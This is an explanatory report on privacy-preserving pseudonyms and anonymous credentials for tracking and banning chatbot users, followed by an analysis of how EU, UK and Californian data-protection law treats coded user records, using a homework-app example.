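Google planned to add real user-level protection by putting an identifier inside the encrypted part of each upload. Programs in the secure hardware could use it to group a user's uploads and cap their combined contribution, without revealing the identifier to Google's other servers. The phone could replace the identifier periodically, but would have to keep the same one throughout the period the guarantee covered. For example, an identifier that changed every week could support a cap on each week's data, but not on a six-month history.

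## Cryptographic pseudonyms that link only within set limits

Google's planned identifier works only if the phone's software follows the rules. A modified phone could send a new identifier with every upload, and the program that caps each user's contribution would then treat one person as many. Google could prevent this by assigning the identifiers itself, but it would then know whose they were. With cryptography, the user's device can create the identifier, and the company can check that each person has only one without learning who anyone is.

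Chaum (1985), in *Security Without Identification*, proposed that people carry a card-sized computer and use a different "digital pseudonym" with each organisation. This was his alternative to a "dossier society", in which organisations combine their records about each person. People might use one pseudonym for a single purchase and another for years with a bank. In Chaum's example, one organisation certifies something about customer 451, and the card converts the certificate so that a second organisation can check it for customer 314. The organisations can't tell that 451 and 314 are the same person, but each can still limit people to one pseudonym and hold them responsible for abuse.

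### A secret that the issuer never sees

The Internet-Draft *BBS per Verifier Linkability* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2026) describes a modern version, which involves a user, a service, and an issuer (such as a government) that decides who is eligible.

1. The user's device picks a random number and sends the issuer a commitment to it, which works like a sealed envelope. The issuer can't read the number, and the user can't change it later.
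2. The issuer checks that the user is eligible. It adds a random number of its own to the sealed one, so that nobody can deliberately copy someone else's secret, and signs the total without seeing it. This is called a blind signature.
3. The device now holds a secret (the total) and the issuer's signature on it. Together they form an anonymous credential.
4. The device combines the secret with a public label to compute a pseudonym. The label can name both the service and the time period, such as "homework app, March".
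5. The device sends the service the pseudonym and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the issuer signed a secret, and that this secret and this label produce this pseudonym.

The result is a scope-limited pseudonym. It stays the same within one service or time period, and nobody can match it to the same person's pseudonym in another. The scope can also cover more than one service. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* gives the example of a pseudonym that links everything a person does in health care but nothing they do elsewhere.

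Like private set intersection, step 4 raises numbers to a secret power. Suppose the secret is 6, a public rule turns the March label into 2 and the April label into 3, and the device keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. The March pseudonym is 18, the remainder from 2⁶ = 64, and the April pseudonym is 16, the remainder from 3⁶ = 729. With numbers this small, anyone could try every possible secret and discover that 6 connects 18 to 16. Real systems use numbers with dozens of digits, which makes that search infeasible. A large quantum computer could still find the secret, so pseudonyms that a company stores today might become linkable later. In Chaum's scheme, by contrast, no amount of computing could link the pseudonyms.

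The proof in step 5 can use the same arithmetic. The device picks a random number, say 5, calculates 2⁵ = 32, and sends the remainder, 9. The service replies with a random challenge, say 4. The device answers 5 + 4 × 6 = 29. The service then checks that 2²⁹ and 9 × 18⁴ leave the same remainder, in this case 13. It can't work out the secret from 29 because it doesn't know the 5, and a device without the secret could pass only by guessing the challenge in advance. The full proof also shows that the issuer signed the secret.

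### Thirty-day periods

Suppose a chatbot company changes each user's pseudonym every 30 days, and a woman becomes dependent on the chatbot over 90 days. A classifier flags 10% of her conversations in the first period, 25% in the second and 45% in the third. Researchers can link her conversations within each period but not across periods. They see three records that appear unrelated and could equally belong to three people with mild, moderate and serious problems.

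The averages may not show the change either. If 1,000 people start using the chatbot every 30 days, follow the same course as this woman and leave after 90 days, the company soon has 1,000 users at each stage. The average then stays at about 27% in every period, even though every user gets worse.

Longer periods split fewer histories, but fixed boundaries still split some. The table's figures are based on the assumption that the first conversation falls on a random day of the period.

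| Length of period | Chance that two conversations ten days apart share a pseudonym | Chance that a 90-day history has a single pseudonym |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 67% | None |
| 90 days | 89% | 1% |
| 180 days | 94% | 51% |
| 365 days | 97% | 76% |

A 90-day period is therefore a poor choice for studying 90-day changes. A year would work much better, but it would link nearly as much of a user's history under one pseudonym as an ordinary account does. Overlapping periods wouldn't solve the problem, because if each conversation carried two pseudonyms that changed on different dates, the company could use the unchanged one to link conversations from before and after the other changed, and so rebuild the whole history.

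### Links that the user approves

The user's device can also link periods afterwards by proving that the same secret produced pseudonyms 18 and 16, again without revealing the secret. Researchers could ask users to link their last three periods for a study, and everyone else's records would stay unlinked. As with donated chat histories, the people who agree may not be typical.

Kalos and Bernstein describe a much broader link, using an invented example about hazardous chemicals. A buyer uses a different pseudonym with each seller, so the sellers can't link the buyer's purchases by comparing records. The sellers report every purchase to a monitor, and the buyer gives the secret only to the monitor, which can then add up everything the buyer has bought.

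A similar monitor could catch someone who splits a dangerous project between several AI companies, which no single company could detect. But it could also link everything that person did under the same secret, with every company and in every period, so thieves and governments would badly want its records. Anyone else who obtained the secret from the user's phone could make the same links. The phone could limit the damage by getting a new credential each period and deleting the old secret, but the user could then no longer approve a link between those periods.

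### Simpler tools

OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "Sign in with" buttons, offers pairwise identifiers, meaning that the company running the login gives each app a different, lasting identifier for the same person. Two apps therefore can't match their users by identifier, and the same is true of two model providers if a developer uses a separate key for each. The login company, however, knows all the identifiers and sees which apps each person signs in to. In *EL PASSO* (2020), the login company instead signs a blinded credential, which the user can present to different websites without linking the visits.

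Privacy Pass, by contrast, proves that someone has a right of access and deliberately prevents linking. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites against attacks, explains how it works in *Anonymous credentials* (2025). The user's device generates a random number and disguises it, and the issuer signs the disguised version. The device removes the disguise and later sends the number and signature to a website as a token. The website checks that the signature is valid and that it hasn't seen the number before. An issuer can limit each user to 100 requests an hour by giving them 100 tokens an hour, but no token reveals anything about the others.

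According to Mozilla (2026), Apple already uses Privacy Pass to authenticate users of Private Cloud Compute, its servers for AI requests from Apple devices, without linking their activity to their identity. This gives users strong protection, but it also means Apple can't use the tokens to find someone whose requests become more desperate over a month.

Anonymous Credit Tokens, a newer design, fall in between. The credential contains a hidden credit balance. After each request, the service returns a new credential with a lower balance, and it can deduct more if the request looks suspicious. The user's device proves that enough credit remains without revealing how much. If a user starts with nine credits and loses three for each flagged conversation, access ends after three flags, but the service never learns which three conversations came from the same person.

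A counter like this could also help with the 90-day problem by recording the number of periods in which the classifier flagged a user. At the end, the user's device would reveal only that number, so researchers could tell lasting problems from passing ones without holding anyone's linked history. They still couldn't read a user's conversations together, so they would miss requests that look harmful only in combination. Users could also discard a credential after being flagged and start again with a new one, unless the issuer allowed each person only one.

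### Barring someone without naming them

A ban on a monthly pseudonym lapses when the month ends. Anonymous blocklisting avoids this by letting a service keep someone out without learning who they are. In one approach from 2007, the service publishes a list of the pseudonyms behind abusive sessions. Whenever someone connects, their device must prove that its secret produced none of those pseudonyms. A banned user can't produce that proof, and everyone else stays anonymous. The drawback is the amount of computation, because the proof must cover every entry. A list of 10,000 bans requires 10,000 comparisons at each login.

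Nymble, designed for people who hide their network address, relies on trusted third parties. After a complaint of abuse, these parties let the website recognise the abuser's later visits for a set period, such as a day, while earlier visits stay unlinked. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites Nymble as evidence that websites can block anonymous users without identifying them.

With a hidden counter, a service can refuse to return an updated credential, but it has to decide while it handles the request. Cloudflare points out that an attack may become apparent only over many requests. The counter helps if each request looks a little suspicious, but not if a human reviewer discovers the problem a week later, when the user has already exchanged the credential for a new one. A list of banned pseudonyms suits AI companies better in this respect, because the reviewer can add the pseudonym stored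 with the conversation.

### Personhood credentials

All these bans fail if the user can get a second credential. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes credentials that show only that the holder is a real person. Each issuer would give a person at most one. Holders would have a different pseudonym with each service, and neither the services nor the issuer could link these pseudonyms, even by working together.

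Adler and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Microsoft, argue that AI makes it cheap to run thousands of convincing fake accounts, and that without an alternative, services may start demanding identity documents. They propose credentials based on the assumption that AI systems can't pass as people offline or break strong cryptography. A website could use the credentials to limit each person to a few accounts and keep suspended users from returning. An AI agent could also carry proof that a real person had authorised it, and that person could lose the ability to authorise agents if the agent caused harm.

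For a chatbot company, the main benefit would be that a banned user couldn't return just by using a new email address. Bans would still be imperfect because Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single one controls access. With five issuers, a banned user could return four times. The company would also need a pseudonym that lasts much longer than a month. In the Tumbler Ridge case, a credential might have exposed the second account, but only if OpenAI had required one from every user. Hundreds of millions of people would then have had to prove that they were real.

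**Exclusion.** Adler and colleagues note that about 850 million people have no official identity document, and that refugees may find it especially hard to get or keep a credential. Issuers could use fingerprints or iris scans instead, but injuries can make these unusable. The harm would be much smaller if services required credentials only for optional features. Researchers who count credential holders would also miss people who can't get or keep a credential.

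**Issuer power.** A government could refuse credentials to dissidents, and a dishonest issuer could issue them to people who don't exist. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits and a choice of issuers. Porcelli analyzes a system based on state identity documents and finds that a state running the issuer would know who held credentials, though not what they read. The state could also revoke someone's identity document, which would cut them off once their existing tokens expired.

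**Lent and stolen credentials.** People could rent their credentials to operators of fake accounts. This has happened with Idena, a network that had all its members take a test at the same time to check that they were human. According to Porcelli, members rented out their keys to "puppeteers". Short expiry dates limit the damage from theft. If people can have only one account with a service, anyone who rents out their credential loses their own access, but that won't deter people who don't want to use the service. *An operational architecture for privacy-by-design in public service applications* (2020) suggests that deterring sharing may require a trusted authority that can link a person's activity across organisations, which would give up much of the privacy.

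**Coercion.** In *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?*, Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that the rule of one identity per person is itself dangerous. He points out that a government or employer could force someone to reveal their secret and then see all their accounts, whereas at present people can keep a second account that nobody knows about. Five issuers wouldn't solve this, because a coercer who knows that everyone can have up to five identities can demand all five.

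Buterin prefers many competing forms of identity, none of them close to universal, with each additional identity harder to get than the last. This seems to suit chatbots, since someone in an abusive marriage may badly need a separate account. But a banned user could also get a new account this way, and no design can fully serve people who need separate accounts without also helping banned users.

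### What companies and governments have built since

The largest system of this kind is World, formerly Worldcoin, which scans people's irises. It announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, and by late 2026 it counted about 18 million verified people.

The European Union requires its member states to offer residents a digital identity wallet by December 2026, and the wallet must be able to create a separate pseudonym for each service that asks for one. But under the current design, a user can delete a pseudonym and get another, so a service can't use it to enforce a limit of one per person. Zero-knowledge proofs from such a wallet take less than a second on a phone, but the EU's reference app doesn't enable them. Porcelli would ideally give each person one pseudonym per website and time period, without tokens, but says the necessary parts aren't ready to deploy. In the meantime, Porcelli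 proposes using the wallet to obtain Privacy Pass tokens.

Most proposals for AI concern agents. Thousands of agents may reach a website from the same few network addresses, so a website that blocks one abusive user may block everyone on the same AI platform. Cloudflare proposes letting the platform vouch for each user anonymously. In its demonstration, an agent receives three credits and spends one each time it fetches a pizza menu.

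In May 2026, Mozilla, Cloudflare, Google's Chrome team and others began sketching a broader system called Private Access Control Tokens. A website where someone already has an account or subscription would vouch for them to other websites without being identified. An agent could carry its user's credentials, or the company that runs the agent could vouch for it. Mozilla says many details still need work and the system needs a rigorous security analysis.

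*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes another way to set limits for automated visitors without tying requests to a particular sender. *STAR* (2026) describes a limiter that runs in secure hardware. One suggested use is in AI services that discuss sensitive subjects such as health, where the limiter is meant to stop a few users from running up large bills.

These proposals are mainly designed to limit how many requests each person can make. An AI company that adopted them instead of accounts would be better protected against floods of automated traffic, but its safety researchers would learn less about how each person's use changed over time.

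### What the pseudonym can't hide

A monthly pseudonym protects someone only if nothing else links their activity across months. With an ordinary chatbot account, the login, payment card and saved chat history all do. For monthly pseudonyms to protect users, a company would have to let people use the chatbot without an account and keep their old chats on their own devices. A user's network address can also link their activity, unless they use a service such as Tor, which hides it.

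Users' writing is harder to deal with because software can sometimes match one person's texts even when their identifiers differ. Buterin notes that 33 bits of information are enough to single out one person in the world (2³³ is about 8.6 billion), and that word choice, topics and times of day all provide some of those bits. He has published anonymously by writing in another language and having an AI model on his own computer translate the text into English, but few chatbot users would go to that trouble.

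To keep monthly pseudonyms separate, a company would have to delete the text at the end of each month and keep only coarse labels, such as whether the classifier had flagged the user.

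## What European data-protection law requires of linked records

Suppose the homework app from the earlier example turns each student's email address into a keyed hash and sends that hash to an AI provider with every request. The provider uses the hashes to count how many students its classifiers flag each month and to block students who keep asking how to make toxins. One student, Anna, lives in Lyon, and nobody has told the provider her name.

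The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. It doesn't apply to anonymous information. Anna's code is plainly personal data for the app, because the app has both her email address and the key. It is less obvious whether the code is also personal data for the provider. If it isn't, the provider has almost no obligations to Anna under the GDPR.

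### The same code in different hands

The leading judgment is the Court of Justice of the EU's *EDPS v SRB* (2025). It concerned the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the SRB invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent 1,104 of their comments to the consultancy Deloitte, each with a code that only the SRB could link to a name (Chiara, 2025, *Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection Law*). Some of the people affected complained that the SRB hadn't told them Deloitte would receive their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which regulates EU institutions, agreed.

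The Court of Justice of the EU held that pseudonymised data can be personal for one holder and not for another. The comments were personal data for the SRB, which could identify everyone who wrote them. They might not be personal data for Deloitte, but only if Deloitte could neither undo the pseudonymisation nor identify the commenters in some other way, such as by comparing the comments with other data. The court didn't decide whether Deloitte met those conditions.

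The duty to tell people who will receive their data applies when an organisation collects the data. At that point the SRB knew who everyone was, so the court didn't need to decide whether Deloitte could later identify them. It sent the case back to a lower court to rule on a separate argument. The judgment interprets the data-protection rules for EU institutions, but their definition of personal data is essentially the same as the GDPR's. The homework app therefore has to tell Anna that an AI provider will receive her requests, even if the provider could never find out who she is.

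The AI provider would struggle to meet the conditions set for Deloitte. A keyed hash, unlike a plain one, stops the provider from matching Anna's code to an email address, but the provider also has the text of her requests, which might include an essay with her name at the top. Under the court's case law, a way of identifying someone doesn't count if it is illegal or would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. An AI agent in the experiment by Lermen and colleagues identified forum users for $1 to $4 each, and it is hard to call that cost disproportionate.

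The provider's warnings to the app are also a problem, because they go to a company that can identify Anna. If the provider reports that the user behind a certain code has asked about toxins, the court's reasoning makes that information personal data for the app company and, indirectly, for the provider too.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a stricter position in its draft *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation*, which it wrote before the judgment. Under the draft, pseudonymised data are personal if anyone could reasonably be expected to combine them with the identifying information, even if a different company holds that information. According to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, the EDPB was still revising the guidelines in early 2026.

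Their practical advice is useful whichever view is right. The company that creates the pseudonyms first defines a "pseudonymisation domain", the people and systems that shouldn't be able to tell whose data they have. It then keeps the key, and anything else that would identify people, outside that domain. In this case the domain includes the provider, so the app keeps its key from the provider.

### Three tests for anonymous data

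The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted for consultation in July, set out three tests for anonymity. Data that pass all three can safely be considered anonymous. If the data fail one, the company has to examine them more closely, but they may still be anonymous.

| Test | The data pass if | How the provider's records could fail |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | Nobody in the data has a unique combination of values | Anna is the only student who has asked about Latin, sailing and epilepsy |
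| No Linkage | Nobody can match a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to the same person's record elsewhere | Another app sends the same code for Anna |
| No Inference | Nobody can use the data to draw a conclusion about a particular person that could affect their rights or interests | The number of students flagged for self-harm rises by one in the week Anna joins |

The wording of the second test follows *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard*, a summary by the law firm William Fry. The third test allows conclusions that come only from general patterns. If most students in the data struggle with algebra, a teacher may guess that Anna does too, but the guess doesn't rely on her records.

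The EDPB defines a record as everything in the data that the holder knows to relate to the same individual, even if it is spread over many rows. A code therefore combines Anna's requests, which would normally each be a separate record, into one larger record. The guidelines warn that larger records are more likely to be unique.

For example, the provider might delete the text and keep only the subject of each request, chosen from a list of ten. Suppose all 50,000 students make the same number of requests, each subject is equally likely, and a student's requests are unrelated to one another. With one request each, about 5,000 students share each subject. Fewer than 1% of students have a unique sequence of subjects after four linked requests, but about 95% do after six. In a small dataset, much less information can make records unique. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part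 framework for ad data* describes an example from the guidelines with five patients, in which sex, date of birth, postcode and diagnosis make every record unique.

A unique sequence identifies Anna only if someone can connect it to her. For example, a classmate might remember what she asked and when. If even one student remains identifiable, the whole dataset counts as personal data unless the provider handles that student's record separately. This is awkward for safety research, because the users with the most extreme histories are often the most important to study and the easiest to single out.

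The EDPB suggests that the company check the third test by producing its results twice, once with a person's record and once without it, and seeing whether the conclusion about that person still follows. This is very close to differential privacy with a user's whole history as the unit of privacy, since a record includes everything the holder has linked to one person.

A company can apply the tests in two ways. Under the simplified approach, it ignores differences between holders and treats the data as personal if anyone's knowledge or resources would be enough to identify someone. The provider's records fail immediately, because the app has the key. The contextual approach looks at what each person or organisation that might realistically obtain the data could do with it. The provider can then argue that the key is out of its reach, but it also has to consider rogue employees and hackers.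 (Anthropic's threat model for its research tool asks similar questions about outsiders.)

Under the contextual approach, one organisation's security also affects the risk to data held by another. The guidelines describe a media company that shares data with a public authority and keeps the information needed to identify people on poorly protected servers. The data are anonymous for the authority, but not for hackers who could both intercept them and break into the servers. Similarly, the provider's logs would be riskier if the homework app stored its key carelessly.

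The app's contract could forbid the provider to identify students, but that wouldn't settle the matter, because the EDPB doesn't treat a contractual promise as equivalent to a legal ban. It also advises against assuming that nobody would want to identify people, since motives change and identification can happen by accident.

### Does blocking a code identify someone?

Suppose the provider deletes all the text and keeps only a list of blocked codes. The provider still doesn't know that one of the codes is Anna's, but she can no longer use the app's AI features.

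The EDPB considers someone identified if they can be distinguished from other people in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even without a name. The guidelines give the example of an advertising company that receives codes based on the features of people's devices and uses them to follow people between websites and choose which adverts to show them. The codes are personal data for the company, even though it never learns who anyone is. A blocklist works the same way, and usually affects the person more than an advert does.

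Not everyone accepts this definition. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* describes an event where some participants wanted the board to reconsider whether singling someone out is enough to make data personal. Others argued that any identifier that lets a company target an individual is personal data. The SRB judgment gives the first group some support, because the court accepted that the comments might not be personal data in Deloitte's hands even though Deloitte had a separate code for each one.

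But Deloitte had no reason to use the codes to treat anyone differently, whereas the provider uses them to decide who gets an answer. The GDPR's preamble also mentions "singling out" as a way of identifying someone. A provider that blocks individual codes should therefore assume that the codes and any requests stored under them are personal data.

The monthly count could still become anonymous if the provider separated it from the blocking system. It could give each student a random code for the month, keep only coarse labels, and delete the original requests and the list connecting the two sets of codes. Publishing only totals with added noise would be even safer.

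### Working for the app or for itself

The GDPR distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which uses data on a controller's behalf. When the provider answers Anna's question about fractions on the app's behalf, it is normally a processor. The EDPB then judges from the app's point of view whether the data are personal. Because the app can identify Anna, they are personal data for the provider too, even if the provider can't identify her.

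The EDPB reasons that companies could otherwise escape the GDPR by outsourcing work to someone who doesn't know the names. The court hasn't confirmed this rule. In the SRB case, the EDPS pointed out that Deloitte was working for the SRB under a contract, but the court decided the appeal without examining that argument.

The provider becomes a controller when it uses the requests for its own purposes. The guidelines compare a retailer that hires an agency to analyse its customer records with a hospital that gives patient data to an independent research institute. The agency has to analyse the records from the retailer's point of view, while the institute can use its own. The provider resembles the agency if it counts flagged students for a report that the app ordered, and the institute if it studies students across hundreds of apps to test its own models.

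If the app asks the provider to block students who break the app's rules, the provider is acting as a processor, but it is probably a controller when it enforces its own usage policy on every app. The provider can therefore have both roles when using the same code, and it can't use its contract as the app's processor to justify its own research.

### What the provider then has to do

Each purpose needs its own justification, and the two purposes here have different requirements.

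| | Counting flagged students | Blocking students |
|---|---|---|
| How long a code must stay the same | One month | As long as the block lasts |
| Likely legal basis | Legitimate interests | Legitimate interests |
| What to keep | Totals, once the count is finished | The code, and enough evidence to review the decision |
| Can the research rules apply? | Possibly | No |

**Legal basis.** To rely on legitimate interests, the provider needs a legitimate aim, must need the data to achieve it, and must check that the students' interests don't outweigh it. The GDPR gives particular weight to children's interests, which matters for a homework app. Preventing people from making toxins is a strong reason for processing data. Blocking requires a stable code, but the monthly count doesn't, so even if the provider already has stable codes for blocking, it should replace them with temporary ones before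 it starts the count.

Anonymising data also requires a legal basis, because it involves processing personal data. The EDPB presumes that the original basis covers this step if it is part of the same activity and serves the same purpose. Anonymising the data immediately and deleting the originals strengthens the case for relying on legitimate interests.

The GDPR forbids companies to use data about health, religion, sexual orientation and some other sensitive subjects unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or research that has a basis in EU or national law. Legitimate interests alone aren't enough. Students will mention their illnesses even if the provider doesn't ask. Under case law that the EDPB cites, the whole dataset counts as sensitive if the provider can't separate those messages from the rest.

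Studying emotional dependence or suicide risk is harder to justify than studying toxins, because a label such as "possible suicidal planning" is probably itself health data. The provider could ask for explicit consent, but then it would miss the students who refuse. Pseudonyms don't solve this problem, which affects many of the studies that most need linked histories.

**Purpose and retention.** Collecting codes to prevent abuse doesn't entitle the provider to use them later for advertising. The GDPR does treat research and statistics as compatible with the original purpose, if the company has suitable safeguards. It sets no fixed time limit for keeping data, but a company may keep them in identifiable form only for as long as it needs them. The provider could delete the code of a student who was never flagged after the monthly count. It could keep a blocked student's code for longer, but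 it would need a separate reason to keep every request that student made.

**Access and erasure.** Suppose Anna emails the provider and asks for a copy of her data. The provider can't find it because it has codes instead of addresses and doesn't have the key. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a company doesn't have to collect extra information just to answer such requests. If it can show that it can't identify her, it must tell her so where possible, and it doesn't have to give her a copy unless she supplies information that lets it find her records. In the SRB case, the Court of Justice of the EU similarly said that a duty that requires identifying someone can't apply to an organisation that has no way to do so.

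The app can solve Anna's problem by computing her code and giving it to her. Under the EDPB's pseudonymisation guidelines, companies should explain, where possible, how people can get their pseudonyms and use them to prove who they are. But the provider shouldn't send a year of conversations to anyone who knows the code, since a thief could have taken it from a log. It would be safer for the app to confirm that the request came from Anna's account.

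If Anna asks the provider to erase everything, the provider will usually have to delete the text it no longer needs. It can probably keep a blocked code while the block is still justified, because otherwise anyone could lift a block by asking for erasure. It can also refuse to erase research data if doing so would make the study impossible or seriously impair it, though deleting one student from a count of 50,000 would rarely do that.

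**Mistakes and automatic blocks.** Suppose the provider's software blocks Anna over an ordinary chemistry assignment. The GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects, and where it allows them, people can usually demand a human review. Being blocked might be serious enough for someone who needs the tool for work or because of a disability, though perhaps not for someone who uses it for homework. In the serious cases, it would be hard to defend a system like OpenAI's for biology and chemistry, in which the company can't unblock an individual identifier.

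The EDPB tells companies not to call data "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people are still identifiable. The app shouldn't tell students that it sends "anonymous codes" when it can match each code to a student.

### When a trend study counts as research

The GDPR relaxes several rules for scientific research, including those on reusing data for new purposes and on erasure. In return, researchers must have safeguards in place and use data that don't identify people whenever such data are enough for the study. The provider could meet the second requirement by using monthly codes for its count.

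The EDPB adopted draft *Guidelines 1/2026* on scientific research in April 2026. Its anonymisation guidelines cite them on when a study's legal basis also covers anonymising the data. The provider can normally rely on that basis if it anonymises students' records as part of the study it collected them for, but it can't presume that the same basis covers anonymising them later for a different project.

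EU governments were also discussing what counts as research. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a February draft of changes to the GDPR, would define research by a project's methods, ethical standards, transparency and verifiability. A company's project could qualify, but not just because the company called it research. A published study with a protocol and outside ethical review would have a much stronger claim than an internal dashboard. Blocking students would not qualify as research, even if the provider used the same classifier for blocking and for a study.

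The draft also makes an exception for sensitive data that end up in AI training or testing sets by accident. This exception wouldn't help a study of suicide risk, because it doesn't apply when a company needs the sensitive data for its purpose.

### The dispute over the definition

These changes are part of the Digital Omnibus, a package the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify the EU's digital laws. Its most disputed change would have redefined personal data so that information wouldn't be personal for a company that had no means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person.

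The Commission's text resembled the SRB judgment but went further on data that a company passes on. It would have made such data personal only for a recipient who could identify people. If the provider sent Anna's code back to the app with a warning, the code would be personal data for the app but not for the provider. Under the judgment, it would indirectly be personal data for both. The Commission also wanted the power to set technical criteria for when pseudonymised data stop being personal.

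Regulators objected to both parts. According to the IAPP, the EDPB and EDPS argued in a joint opinion that the definition should describe "what personal data is, instead of what it is not". They also thought the Commission shouldn't use secondary rules to decide what falls outside the law. A commentary in the National Law Review raises the problem of blocking. A company that can't name someone may still use a persistent identifier to track them or make decisions about them, and a definition that focuses on identification could miss this.

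The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, removed the new definition from its February draft. It proposed instead that the EDPB write guidelines on when pseudonymised data may no longer be personal for certain companies. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed the change in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In comments submitted by France, Poland and Romania (2026), France welcomed the change because it kept the current definition as the court interprets it. Poland also welcomed it, but was open to dealing with the issue another way.

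The D9+ business federations (2026), from 11 countries including Ireland, Spain and Poland, wanted the Commission's version back and warned that dropping it would undermine some of the package's most important simplifications. Barczentewicz (2026) argued in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that the Council was giving more power to interpret the law to the same regulators whose "maximalist readings" had made reform necessary.

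The Council's critics are right that a small company that receives coded data would find a clear rule in the law easier to follow than long guidelines that the EDPB can revise. But the court has already accepted that the same data can be personal for one company and not for another, and dropping the new definition doesn't change that. The Commission's definition would have mattered most when data move between companies, where it would have reduced protection. It could also have encouraged a provider that blocks codes without knowing any names to argue that the GDPR doesn't apply to it.

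In April, a Council of the EU note described a second draft that still left out the new definition and added an article on pseudonymisation. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that governments had agreed their final negotiating position on 21 October. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, this position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation. The position also makes it easier to use sensitive data to train AI. The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), criticised this as one of several "massive loopholes for AI".

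The European Parliament has to settle its own position before the two can negotiate a final text. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analysed more than 1,000 amendments that members of Parliament had proposed on privacy alone. As of early December 2026, Parliament hadn't agreed a position, so the existing definition and the SRB judgment still applied to Anna's code.

### Britain and California

The UK kept the GDPR's definition of personal data when it left the EU, and its regulator also accepts that data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. The regulator's guidance tests anonymity against a "motivated intruder", a determined person who starts with no inside knowledge. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes blocking somewhat easier to justify, because companies that need personal data to prevent crime or protect vulnerable people no longer have to weigh that aim against the individual's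 interests. The Act also states that commercial work can count as scientific research.

California's Consumer Privacy Act is more explicit about codes. It lists a "unique pseudonym" among the persistent identifiers that can make information personal. To treat data as de-identified, a company must take reasonable measures to prevent anyone from linking them to a person, publicly promise not to re-identify them, and bind recipients by contract. Someone in Anna's position could ask a company to delete her data, but the company could keep what it reasonably needs for security, which would probably include a blocked code.
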